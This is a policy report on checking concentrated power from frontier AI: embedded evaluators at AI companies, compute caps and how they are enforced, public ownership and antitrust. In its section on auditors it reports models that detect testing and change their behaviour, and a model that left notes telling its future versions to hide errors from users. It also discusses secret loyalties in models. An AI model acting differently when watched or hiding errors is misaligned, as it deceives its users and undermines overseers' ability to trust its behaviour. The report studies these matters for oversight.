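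Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later gave up any veto over METR's findings, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story republished by NDTV. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material.

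OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and did not mention that stronger pledge.

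The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for oversight of powerful actors, because it keeps internal deployment out of public view. Transluce will at least send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's assessment also covers internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

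Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. While OpenAI was still finalising its contracts, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on what deep access can achieve comes from a separate project that METR began before Amodei made his promise. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

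METR had also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but gave readers much less sense of how close the company was to the threshold.

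METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who saw only the public report would have struggled to reach that judgement.

The public learned more from METR than it would have from the company alone, but it still could not check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

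### Would openness help rivals?

Anthropic's defence of those redactions is also the main objection to opening AI research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also had a financial reason for secrecy, because the information was commercially sensitive and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

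Kokotajlo predicts that foreign intelligence services, including China's, will learn most of what would be disclosed anyway, and argues that a safety case does little to help anyone build AI faster. His argument is convincing for test scores and safety arguments, which show what a model can do without showing how to make one. It does not cover training methods, where a rival may know that a method exists but still lack the details.

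The AI Futures Project accepts that methods would leak to covert projects. Its main remedy is to slow the discovery of new methods, which requires a deal with China and limits on research compute. Without such a deal, a company that published its methods would give up its advantage while its competitors kept theirs. Total research transparency therefore makes much more sense as part of an agreement than for one company or country alone. The AI Futures Project also expects leading companies to resist transparency, and worries that they might avoid research that could embarrass them if they could no longer hide the results.

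Giving secrets to auditors instead of the public reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and, in a later incident, probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an evaluator that works inside several frontier companies is an attractive target for spies.

### Can auditors understand what they see?

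Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure loses its value as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. His first example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its manufacturer treats the method as a trade secret, so a legal duty to reveal the method would let any competent statistician check it. Recent frontier models, however, can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and Rost says even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

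Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He rated the six cases alone, and he notes that the arrangements governing the most capable AI are also the weakest institutions in his sample, so either the AI's capability or the institutions' weakness could explain the result. The behaviour itself has better support, since Apollo and OpenAI have shown in joint research that models may act differently when they know someone is testing them. OpenAI also found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

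Embedded evaluators can partly solve this problem because they can study more than the tests they set. Apollo plans to examine whether training rewards subversion and whether models attempt it during real work inside OpenAI. A model has less reason to treat ordinary work as a test, although it might learn to suspect monitoring everywhere. Transluce can read a model's raw written reasoning, which may reveal a plan that doesn't appear in its final answer. This helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

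Even expert auditors can be unsure how to interpret what they find. METR reports that much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. More auditors would not remove that uncertainty, though a wider group might notice explanations the first group had missed.

Many of the facts that matter for leverage are also much easier to understand than a model's reasoning. An auditor can find out who is allowed to use an unreleased model, whether one executive can switch off its safeguards, and whether anyone reviews how that executive uses the model. A model's secret loyalties are the important exception, because the evidence may be in its weights and the people responsible have strong reasons to hide it.

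### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts people from the AI laboratories. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

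The objection about money applies to some auditors less than others. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models, and it uses some of that access for its own research and engineering. METR also secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

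Accenture has a clearer conflict. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's independence is less certain. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

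METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is good evidence that an evaluator chosen by the company can still publish unwelcome findings. It does not rebut Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its inspectors, an AI developer can let a voluntary agreement lapse. Illinois will close part of this gap from 2028 by requiring audits by law, though developers will still choose and hire the auditor.

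## Caps on computing power

An auditor can report that one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, but only a leverage limit can restrict what the company does with that lead. The best-developed proposals for hard limits would cap computing power, mainly to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) rather than to spread power more evenly.

### What makes compute governable

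*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for governing AI through compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips that use a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a government can stop people from buying chips far more easily than from copying software. It is also quantifiable, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

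A few companies control the supply of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds these companies therefore affects almost every buyer.

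Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, measure clusters of chips in H100s, using that Nvidia chip as a common unit. They think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Large concentrations of compute are therefore the easiest to govern, which suits an approach aimed at powerful actors.

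The dispute over legal triggers showed that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still favors compute over capability tests as the basis for a cap, because tests can miss dangers nobody has anticipated.

### Three caps with different effects

A rule can cap compute in three ways:

- A training cap limits the total FLOP that go into one model.
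- A speed cap limits the FLOP per second that an AI system can use while it runs.
- A holdings cap limits how many chips one owner controls.

A training cap limits capability for everyone, because nobody may build a model above the threshold, but it does little about leverage. If two companies have the same permitted model, but one has a million H100s and the other has 10,000, the first can run a hundred times as many copies. Only a holdings cap would directly narrow that gap.

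The effect of a speed cap depends on what counts as one system. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ FLOP per second by 2030. If a cap of 10²⁰ applied to each copy of a model separately, that company could run a thousand copies at full speed and combine their work. If the cap treated cooperating copies as one system, the company could not direct all its compute at a single task. Even then, one system at the cap could have a lot of leverage, since 10²⁰ FLOP per second matches the computation of 1,000 to 10 million people on the human brain estimates that Davidson and colleagues use.

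### Two proposals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training cap and a speed cap in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement with a much lower training cap. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. An earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also had a ban above a set level of compute as its main provision.

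| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training that developers must report | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Training ban | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Running speed | Report above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second; ban above 10²⁰ | No general cap; existing models can keep running under monitoring |
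| Clusters under special control | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s | Above 16 H100s |
| One owner's total holdings | No cap | No cap |

Neither proposal caps the total computing power one owner can hold, although such a cap would limit leverage most directly. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips limits only what an owner can keep outside the monitoring system, so a company could own a million chips if it declared them all.

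Aguirre's caps were above anything in use when he published them. No system had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second is roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a system's compute total includes every computation that could have affected an output, including the work of other AI models, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A distilled model therefore inherits the training compute of the stronger model it learned from. The start-up's model in the earlier comparison of triggers would total about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the start-up would have to report it.

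The same rule seems to treat copies that use one another's results as one system. A company could get around the speed cap by having employees substantially rework the results before passing them on. But it would then depend on employees who could refuse, which would preserve some of the check that AI could otherwise remove.

Aguirre writes that unless the caps are quite low, they are unlikely to stop human-level AI from causing serious disruption. In an earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), he expected even systems below the limits to be very disruptive. He therefore also proposes licensing and strict liability, under which developers would be responsible by default for harm from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous.

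The MIRI draft relies more on inspection. Developers would have to submit their code and data before training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

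Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster above 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. A register would list each facility's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, with updates at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move small clusters to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Any member state could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. If the agreement's Executive Council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. At first the council would consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues would also have each country run its own intelligence effort.

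### What 16 chips could train

The largest cluster that could stay off MIRI's register has 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and a realistic training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. There are about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so one chip performs:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year

Sixteen chips perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. They would reach the agreement's three thresholds after these times:

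| Threshold | FLOP | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval | 10²² | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster would reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days and the threshold for the ban on new training in two years. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast. Their draft counts those faster operations in full, so a regulator should plan for these shorter times. On either estimate, a single hidden cluster could break the reporting rule within weeks but would take years to train a banned model.

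### Enforcement in four steps

Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings rest on one researcher's reading of the published literature, so classified or proprietary work may be further along. They fit into a sequence of four steps:

1. **Register the chips.** Each AI chip gets an identity at the factory, and officials track it until someone destroys it. Ansari rates a registry as near-term. Analysts can already use customs data to find some smuggling routes.
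2. **Check the customers.** Cloud providers verify who is renting large amounts of compute, who owns the customer and what the compute is for. They can count the hours of chip use without reading the customer's code. These checks are near-term, and providers can already cut off customers who break the rules.
3. **Inspect the sites.** Inspectors compare the chips in a building with the register and look for undeclared ones. They can do this now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.
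4. **Build limits into the hardware.** A chip counts its own operations and slows down or stops when its cryptographic licence runs out. One design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ansari finds that this kind of metering still needs research and has no working prototype. Development could take from 18 months to four years, and new chips would need about four more years to spread widely enough.

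Location checks are closer to use than the other hardware mechanisms. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation, in which employers withhold some tax before paying wages and auditors look for the rest later. Customer checks and hardware limits are meant to prevent violations, while inspections find those that occur. Without inspections, a cap would depend on the figures developers chose to report.

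The mechanisms that are ready suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. Rival states need stronger proof, and the mechanisms that could provide it are the least mature. *Keep the Future Human* is more optimistic, claiming that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. H100s have counters that track their operations, but according to Ansari, engineers designed these for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so a determined owner might falsify the figures. The existing hardware might be good enough to monitor a company that broadly cooperates, but it is too weak for a state that wants to cheat.

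The MIRI draft puts inspectors in the data centres and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. An agreement could therefore start without waiting for unfinished hardware, though it might leave a lot of expensive equipment idle.

### Training split across sites

A developer could try to evade a cap by spreading one training run over many small clusters, or over several cloud providers that each see only part of it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above MIRI's approval threshold but less than a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. It is still unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training runs.

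A lower cap is easier to evade in this way. Suppose someone hides 100 clusters of 16 H100s, which would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If the clusters could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ in 50 years. The higher cap is much easier to verify, but it leaves far more powerful models legal.

Scher and colleagues count chips that run a job together as one cluster, even if they are in different places, so the hidden clusters would be illegal but hard to find. Cloud providers could share records to catch customers who split their work between them, much as banks look for people who divide a large payment to avoid reporting rules. This would not help with privately owned chips.

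The MIRI draft would also restrict research into decentralised training and into methods that let developers build the same model with less compute. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Enforcing a low cap could therefore mean monitoring a whole profession, which is far narrower than population surveillance but much more intrusive than inspecting a few companies' data centres.

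### Law-abiding developers stop first

Developers who ignore a cap can overtake those who follow it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Both proposals include measures for countries that do not take part. Aguirre's would begin with a pause in the United States, whose government would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. The MIRI agreement would normally deny AI chips to states that stayed outside it. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its hardware by military force.

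These measures should work reasonably well against companies, which need suppliers and customers and have assets that a court can reach. They are less convincing against a major power that already has a large stock of chips. An attack on its data centres could start a war, and the threat of attack gives it a reason to hide them. A national cap still makes sense if its purpose is to restrain companies at home, but the government has to accept that it may lose some of its lead to foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their full agreement and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

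### An equal cap preserves unequal positions

A company that has already trained a model above a new cap has an advantage that its competitors can no longer legally match. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The agreement they propose would let people keep using those models, because many of the weights are public and can't be recalled. Developers of open-weight models would get no such advantage, but the owner of a secret model would keep it, and whoever owned the most chips could still run the most copies.

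A training cap stops the gap between models from growing, which is useful if the main fear is a sudden jump by one developer. But a government that wanted to reduce existing leads would also have to limit how much computing power companies hold or make them share access.

Arms control offers precedents for a holdings cap. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union barred each side from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced navies to scrap dozens of large ships. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties to show that states have agreed to limits below what they already had. A similar rule for chips would need to count the compute an actor directs as well as the chips it owns, because otherwise a company could avoid the cap by selling its data centres and renting them back.

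### Who controls the off switch

Whoever issues the licences that keep chips running gains leverage over everyone who uses the chips. In Keep the Future Human, the "governor" that issues them is by default the company that sells the chips. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could disable chips remotely if they could not verify compliance. Ansari thinks many states will find it unacceptable for so few to hold such power, and warns that it could also help large AI companies shut out smaller ones or help authoritarian governments suppress research. Countries that have few advanced chips would have little say in how anyone used this power.

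One remedy is to require several parties to agree. Aguirre suggests that a chip could need signed permission from a set number of independent governors, and other designs would require approval from a majority of a group of governments. This resembles the safeguards Bostrom wanted for his surveillance system. Ansari calls such shared control speculative because nobody has built a prototype or worked out what should happen when a party fails to respond.

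Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their agreement, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is far off, governments would be accepting a definite concentration of power now to prevent a speculative one.

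The power to enforce a cap also depends on a few countries continuing to dominate chipmaking. Ansari estimates that this power could end between about 2032 and 2036, as other countries learn to make advanced chips and distributed training improves. The hardware limits could take six to eight years to develop and spread, so even a programme started in 2026 might finish too late.

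## Limits on exclusive access, ownership and market share

A government worried about one actor's lead over others can try to limit that lead. Shared-access rules give several independent actors the same capability. Forced diffusion makes it expensive to keep a technology closed. Public ownership gives the state votes in AI companies, and antitrust law stops a company from gaining or keeping a dominant market position by unfair means. Each of these measures limits an actor's position relative to others, so the total amount of AI in the world can keep growing.

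### Several holders and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues would ideally make every capability public, because nobody can have exclusive access to something everyone has. Some capabilities are too dangerous for that, so they recommend a different degree of sharing for each type:

- **Strategy**, such as political planning and forecasting, should normally be open to everyone.
- **Cyber** capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the armed forces, and later to more users.
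- **AI research** capabilities should go to employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty that others lack the tools to find.
- **Military** capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee them.

If a developer keeps strategic capabilities from the public, Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. These outsiders would include auditors, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments. Legislators with an older model could do little to check a president with a much better one. Equal access to a model may still leave outsiders far behind if they have less compute, because the best results can require a lot of it.

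Davidson and colleagues warn that blocking everyone from using a dangerous capability works only if nobody can get around the guardrails, because a single person who did would have exclusive access to it.

Supplier diversity applies the same idea to purchasing. If an army buys its robots from three manufacturers, a secret loyalty in one manufacturer's products affects only part of the force. But if all three use the same developer's AI, that developer could still compromise every robot, so Davidson and colleagues want AI from several developers to be used both in designing the weapons and in piloting them.

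If an army bought its robots equally from three suppliers, a third of the force would still be exposed to each supplier. Davidson has suggested that controlling 10 per cent could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. An army would need more than ten suppliers to keep each below that share, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Supplier diversity therefore protects against a coup only if the remaining robots can resist and somebody orders them to. It also would not protect against a commander whom every robot openly obeys. To reduce that risk, Davidson and colleagues suggest giving many officers small groups of weapons, or requiring several people to approve an order to a large group.

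### Buterin's case for forced diffusion

In his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a remedy for the whole economy. He argues that people have good reason to fear big government, big business and mobs, even though they depend on much of what these forces provide. Large organisations used to be held back because they were clumsy and because their knowledge leaked out as staff changed jobs and competitors copied products. Buterin thinks automation is making large organisations less clumsy, while closed software and hardware slow the leaks.

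He worries about scale because an organisation with twice the resources may make more than twice the progress. Suppose progress grows with resources raised to the power 1.1. Doubling resources then multiplies progress by 2¹·¹, or about 2.14. If the smaller organisation grows from 1 to 1.2 in a year, the larger one grows from 2 to about 2.43, and its lead widens from 2 times the smaller one's resources to 2.02 times. After ten years at these rates, the lead is about 2.3 times. Copying can reverse the trend. If the smaller organisation also gains a tenth of the difference between them each year, it reaches 1.3 after the first year, and the lead shrinks to 1.87 times.

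If the exponent were exactly 1, the lead would stay at a factor of 2, and if it were below 1, the lead would shrink even without copying. Nobody has measured the exponent for frontier AI. Davidson and colleagues describe a growing number of developers, which is some evidence that copying has kept pace so far.

Buterin also distinguishes the diffusion of use from the diffusion of control. Hundreds of millions of people can use a closed product without being able to study it, change it or keep it running against the maker's wishes. A chatbot on a company's servers is an extreme case, as users of Fable and Mythos found when Anthropic withdrew both in June. He proposes several ways to spread control along with use:

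- **Interoperability without permission.** People could build products that connect to an existing one without asking its maker. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this "adversarial interoperability", and ad blockers and unofficial social-media apps are examples. A comparable tool for AI might move a user's history from one assistant to a competitor's.
- **A tax on closedness.** The rate would rise with how proprietary a product is and fall to zero for a company that shared its technology, for example by making it open source. Buterin compares the mechanism to the EU's carbon border charge, which taxes imports according to the emissions from making them.
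- **Standards mandates.** Governments could require products to work together, as the EU did when it made USB-C the common charging port for phones.

He prefers this to a wealth tax for two reasons. First, his measures target the combination of great power and closed technology rather than everyone who is rich, and they might make the economy more efficient because more people could build on each invention. Second, forced diffusion could apply to states as well as companies, since countries that share technology could shut out those that refuse. A wealth tax restrains only rich people, so it does nothing about an authoritarian government and might leave a country weaker against one.

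The tax is harder to apply to AI than to phones. Someone has to decide whether a model with public weights but secret training data is half open or mostly closed. A trading firm that uses its model only in-house sells no product to tax. The larger problem is that the tax would encourage developers to publish weights, which nobody can recall if they turn out to be dangerous. Buterin recognises that wider access to powerful technology makes the world more dangerous in some ways, and wants to pair it with investment in defensive technology. A government could also exempt dangerous capabilities from the tax, but those are often the ones that give their owner the most leverage.

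### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own the leading AI companies jointly with their investors. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 18 June 2026) would impose a tax that companies pay in shares. The tax would cover chipmakers as well as developers, because it would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train.

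Bernie Sanders's bill would require each company it covers to issue new shares until a public fund held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the fund. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent, even if those votes came from a special class of shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes the tax as one-time, but the bill also covers later share issues, so a company that gave its staff ten new shares would owe the fund ten more.

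A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would put its own representatives on each company's board, where they could pursue worker welfare, public safety and the bill's other goals even at the expense of profits. It would publish its votes at least every quarter.

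With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any ordinary shareholder resolution but would need at least one ally to pass one. Its directors would also be well placed to ask who may use an unreleased model, though they could still miss a secret loyalty or a private instruction from the chief executive. Public ownership divides control over a company's leverage but doesn't reduce that leverage, because the company's AI remains as capable as before.

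The American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute, objects to that transfer of control. Its paper *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that companies would use their government directors to win contracts and obtain rules that keep competitors out. It also warns that directors with the same goals in every boardroom could lead competing companies to act together. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce this. The objection is serious for anyone worried about concentrated power, because seven people would have half the votes in nearly every important AI company in the country.

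Other critics point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders praises, limits itself to 10 per cent of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. A 10 per cent stake provides a share of the profits without control of the company, while Sanders wants the public to have a say in its decisions. OpenAI's own proposal, a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, is closer to the Norwegian model. Such a fund would distribute money without changing who holds leverage, unless it had votes and used them.

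The payments promised under Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund are uncertain. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But TAG24 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making, and companies without profits rarely pay dividends. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell its shares, so it is unclear where much of the cash would come from. Sanders's office argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had invested, but the payments would shrink.

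The Center Square, a news service, quotes analysts who expect the tax to drive companies abroad. The bill partly guards against this by treating a company that moves its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders still own more than half of it. That rule would not cover a start-up incorporated abroad from the start. In June, TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

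### Antitrust and structural separation

Competition authorities can already act against dominant companies. American law forbids certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, and mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but it does not forbid monopoly itself. A developer that moved far ahead through its own research would therefore break no antitrust law. If it kept its best model for itself, that model would also have no market share to measure.

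Courts have also been reluctant to break up technology companies. Two federal judges found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in online search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke it up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). The advertising ruling came on 2 September 2026. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. Google must instead connect its tools to an open-source bidding standard and let publishers take their data elsewhere, under six years of supervision. These duties resemble Buterin's interoperability more than a breakup. They make it easier for customers to leave, but a company can meet them and remain just as large.

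Merger control may have more effect, because regulators can use it before a company becomes dominant. In September, Nvidia confirmed a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish and download open-weight models. Justice Department officials want to know whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which AI reaches users, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also asked whether Nvidia pressures its customers. The inquiry may not lead to any action, and Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers.

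European officials are examining the same purchase but may struggle to review it formally. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that a merger normally qualifies for EU review only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million a year. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier, similarly small purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, and the court was due to rule in December. Revenue is a poor test for whether to review this purchase because much of Hugging Face's importance comes from developers who pay it nothing. Ten civil-society groups fear that Nvidia could steer open-source AI towards its own chips, replacing Europe's dependence on a few models with dependence on one chipmaker.

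Structural separation would go further by barring a company from combining certain businesses. Sanders's bill includes a version that would give AI companies 90 days to give up all their other businesses, their shares in non-AI companies and their joint ventures with them. Google could not own both a search engine and a frontier laboratory, so it could no longer use search profits to pay for AI research. However, the bill treats chips, data centres, models and robots as one kind of business. A single company could still own all four, which gives it more leverage than owning a laboratory and a search engine.

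Antitrust law can also make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. On 18 September, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development after Amodei called for "coordinated pacing". The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow such coordination. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement to slow down could prevent a reckless race, but it could also protect the companies already ahead. An exemption limited to specified safety measures, with a regulator present at the talks, would be easier to defend than a broad one.

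### What happened when regulators limited big banks

Banking has a longer record of rules that treat size as a danger. Since 1994, US law has barred regulators from approving an interstate bank merger that would give one bank more than 10 per cent of the country's insured-bank deposits. The rule is easy to check, but it covers only growth by acquisition, and JPMorgan Chase passed 10 per cent anyway. It could still buy First Republic in 2023 because the law exempts failing banks.

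A similar cap on AI mergers could have stopped some purchases, but it would not have kept any leading developer from training a better model or building its own data centres. The exception for emergencies is also risky, because rescuing a failing firm can concentrate the market further. In the same year, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, combining the country's two largest banks. If a leading AI developer went bankrupt, its strongest competitor might be the quickest buyer for its weights and chips, so lawmakers drafting a merger law would need to decide in advance whether to allow such a sale.

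International banking standards make size costly without forbidding it. The Basel leverage ratio, which limits financial leverage, requires a bank's core capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to equal at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, however safe they look. A bank with $1 trillion in exposures needs at least $30 billion. The largest banks also face a surcharge based on their size, their links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. A surcharge of 2.5 per cent adds $25 billion to the shareholders' capital required of a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. Regulators therefore do not have to set a maximum size, and a bank can lower its surcharge by shrinking.

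The *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, found that the largest banks had much more capital and had become easier to wind down. They still borrowed more cheaply because investors expected a rescue, but this advantage had shrunk. The evaluation found that the benefits to society clearly exceeded the costs, with no large fall in lending. It also reported remaining obstacles to closing a failed bank, which the Credit Suisse case later confirmed.

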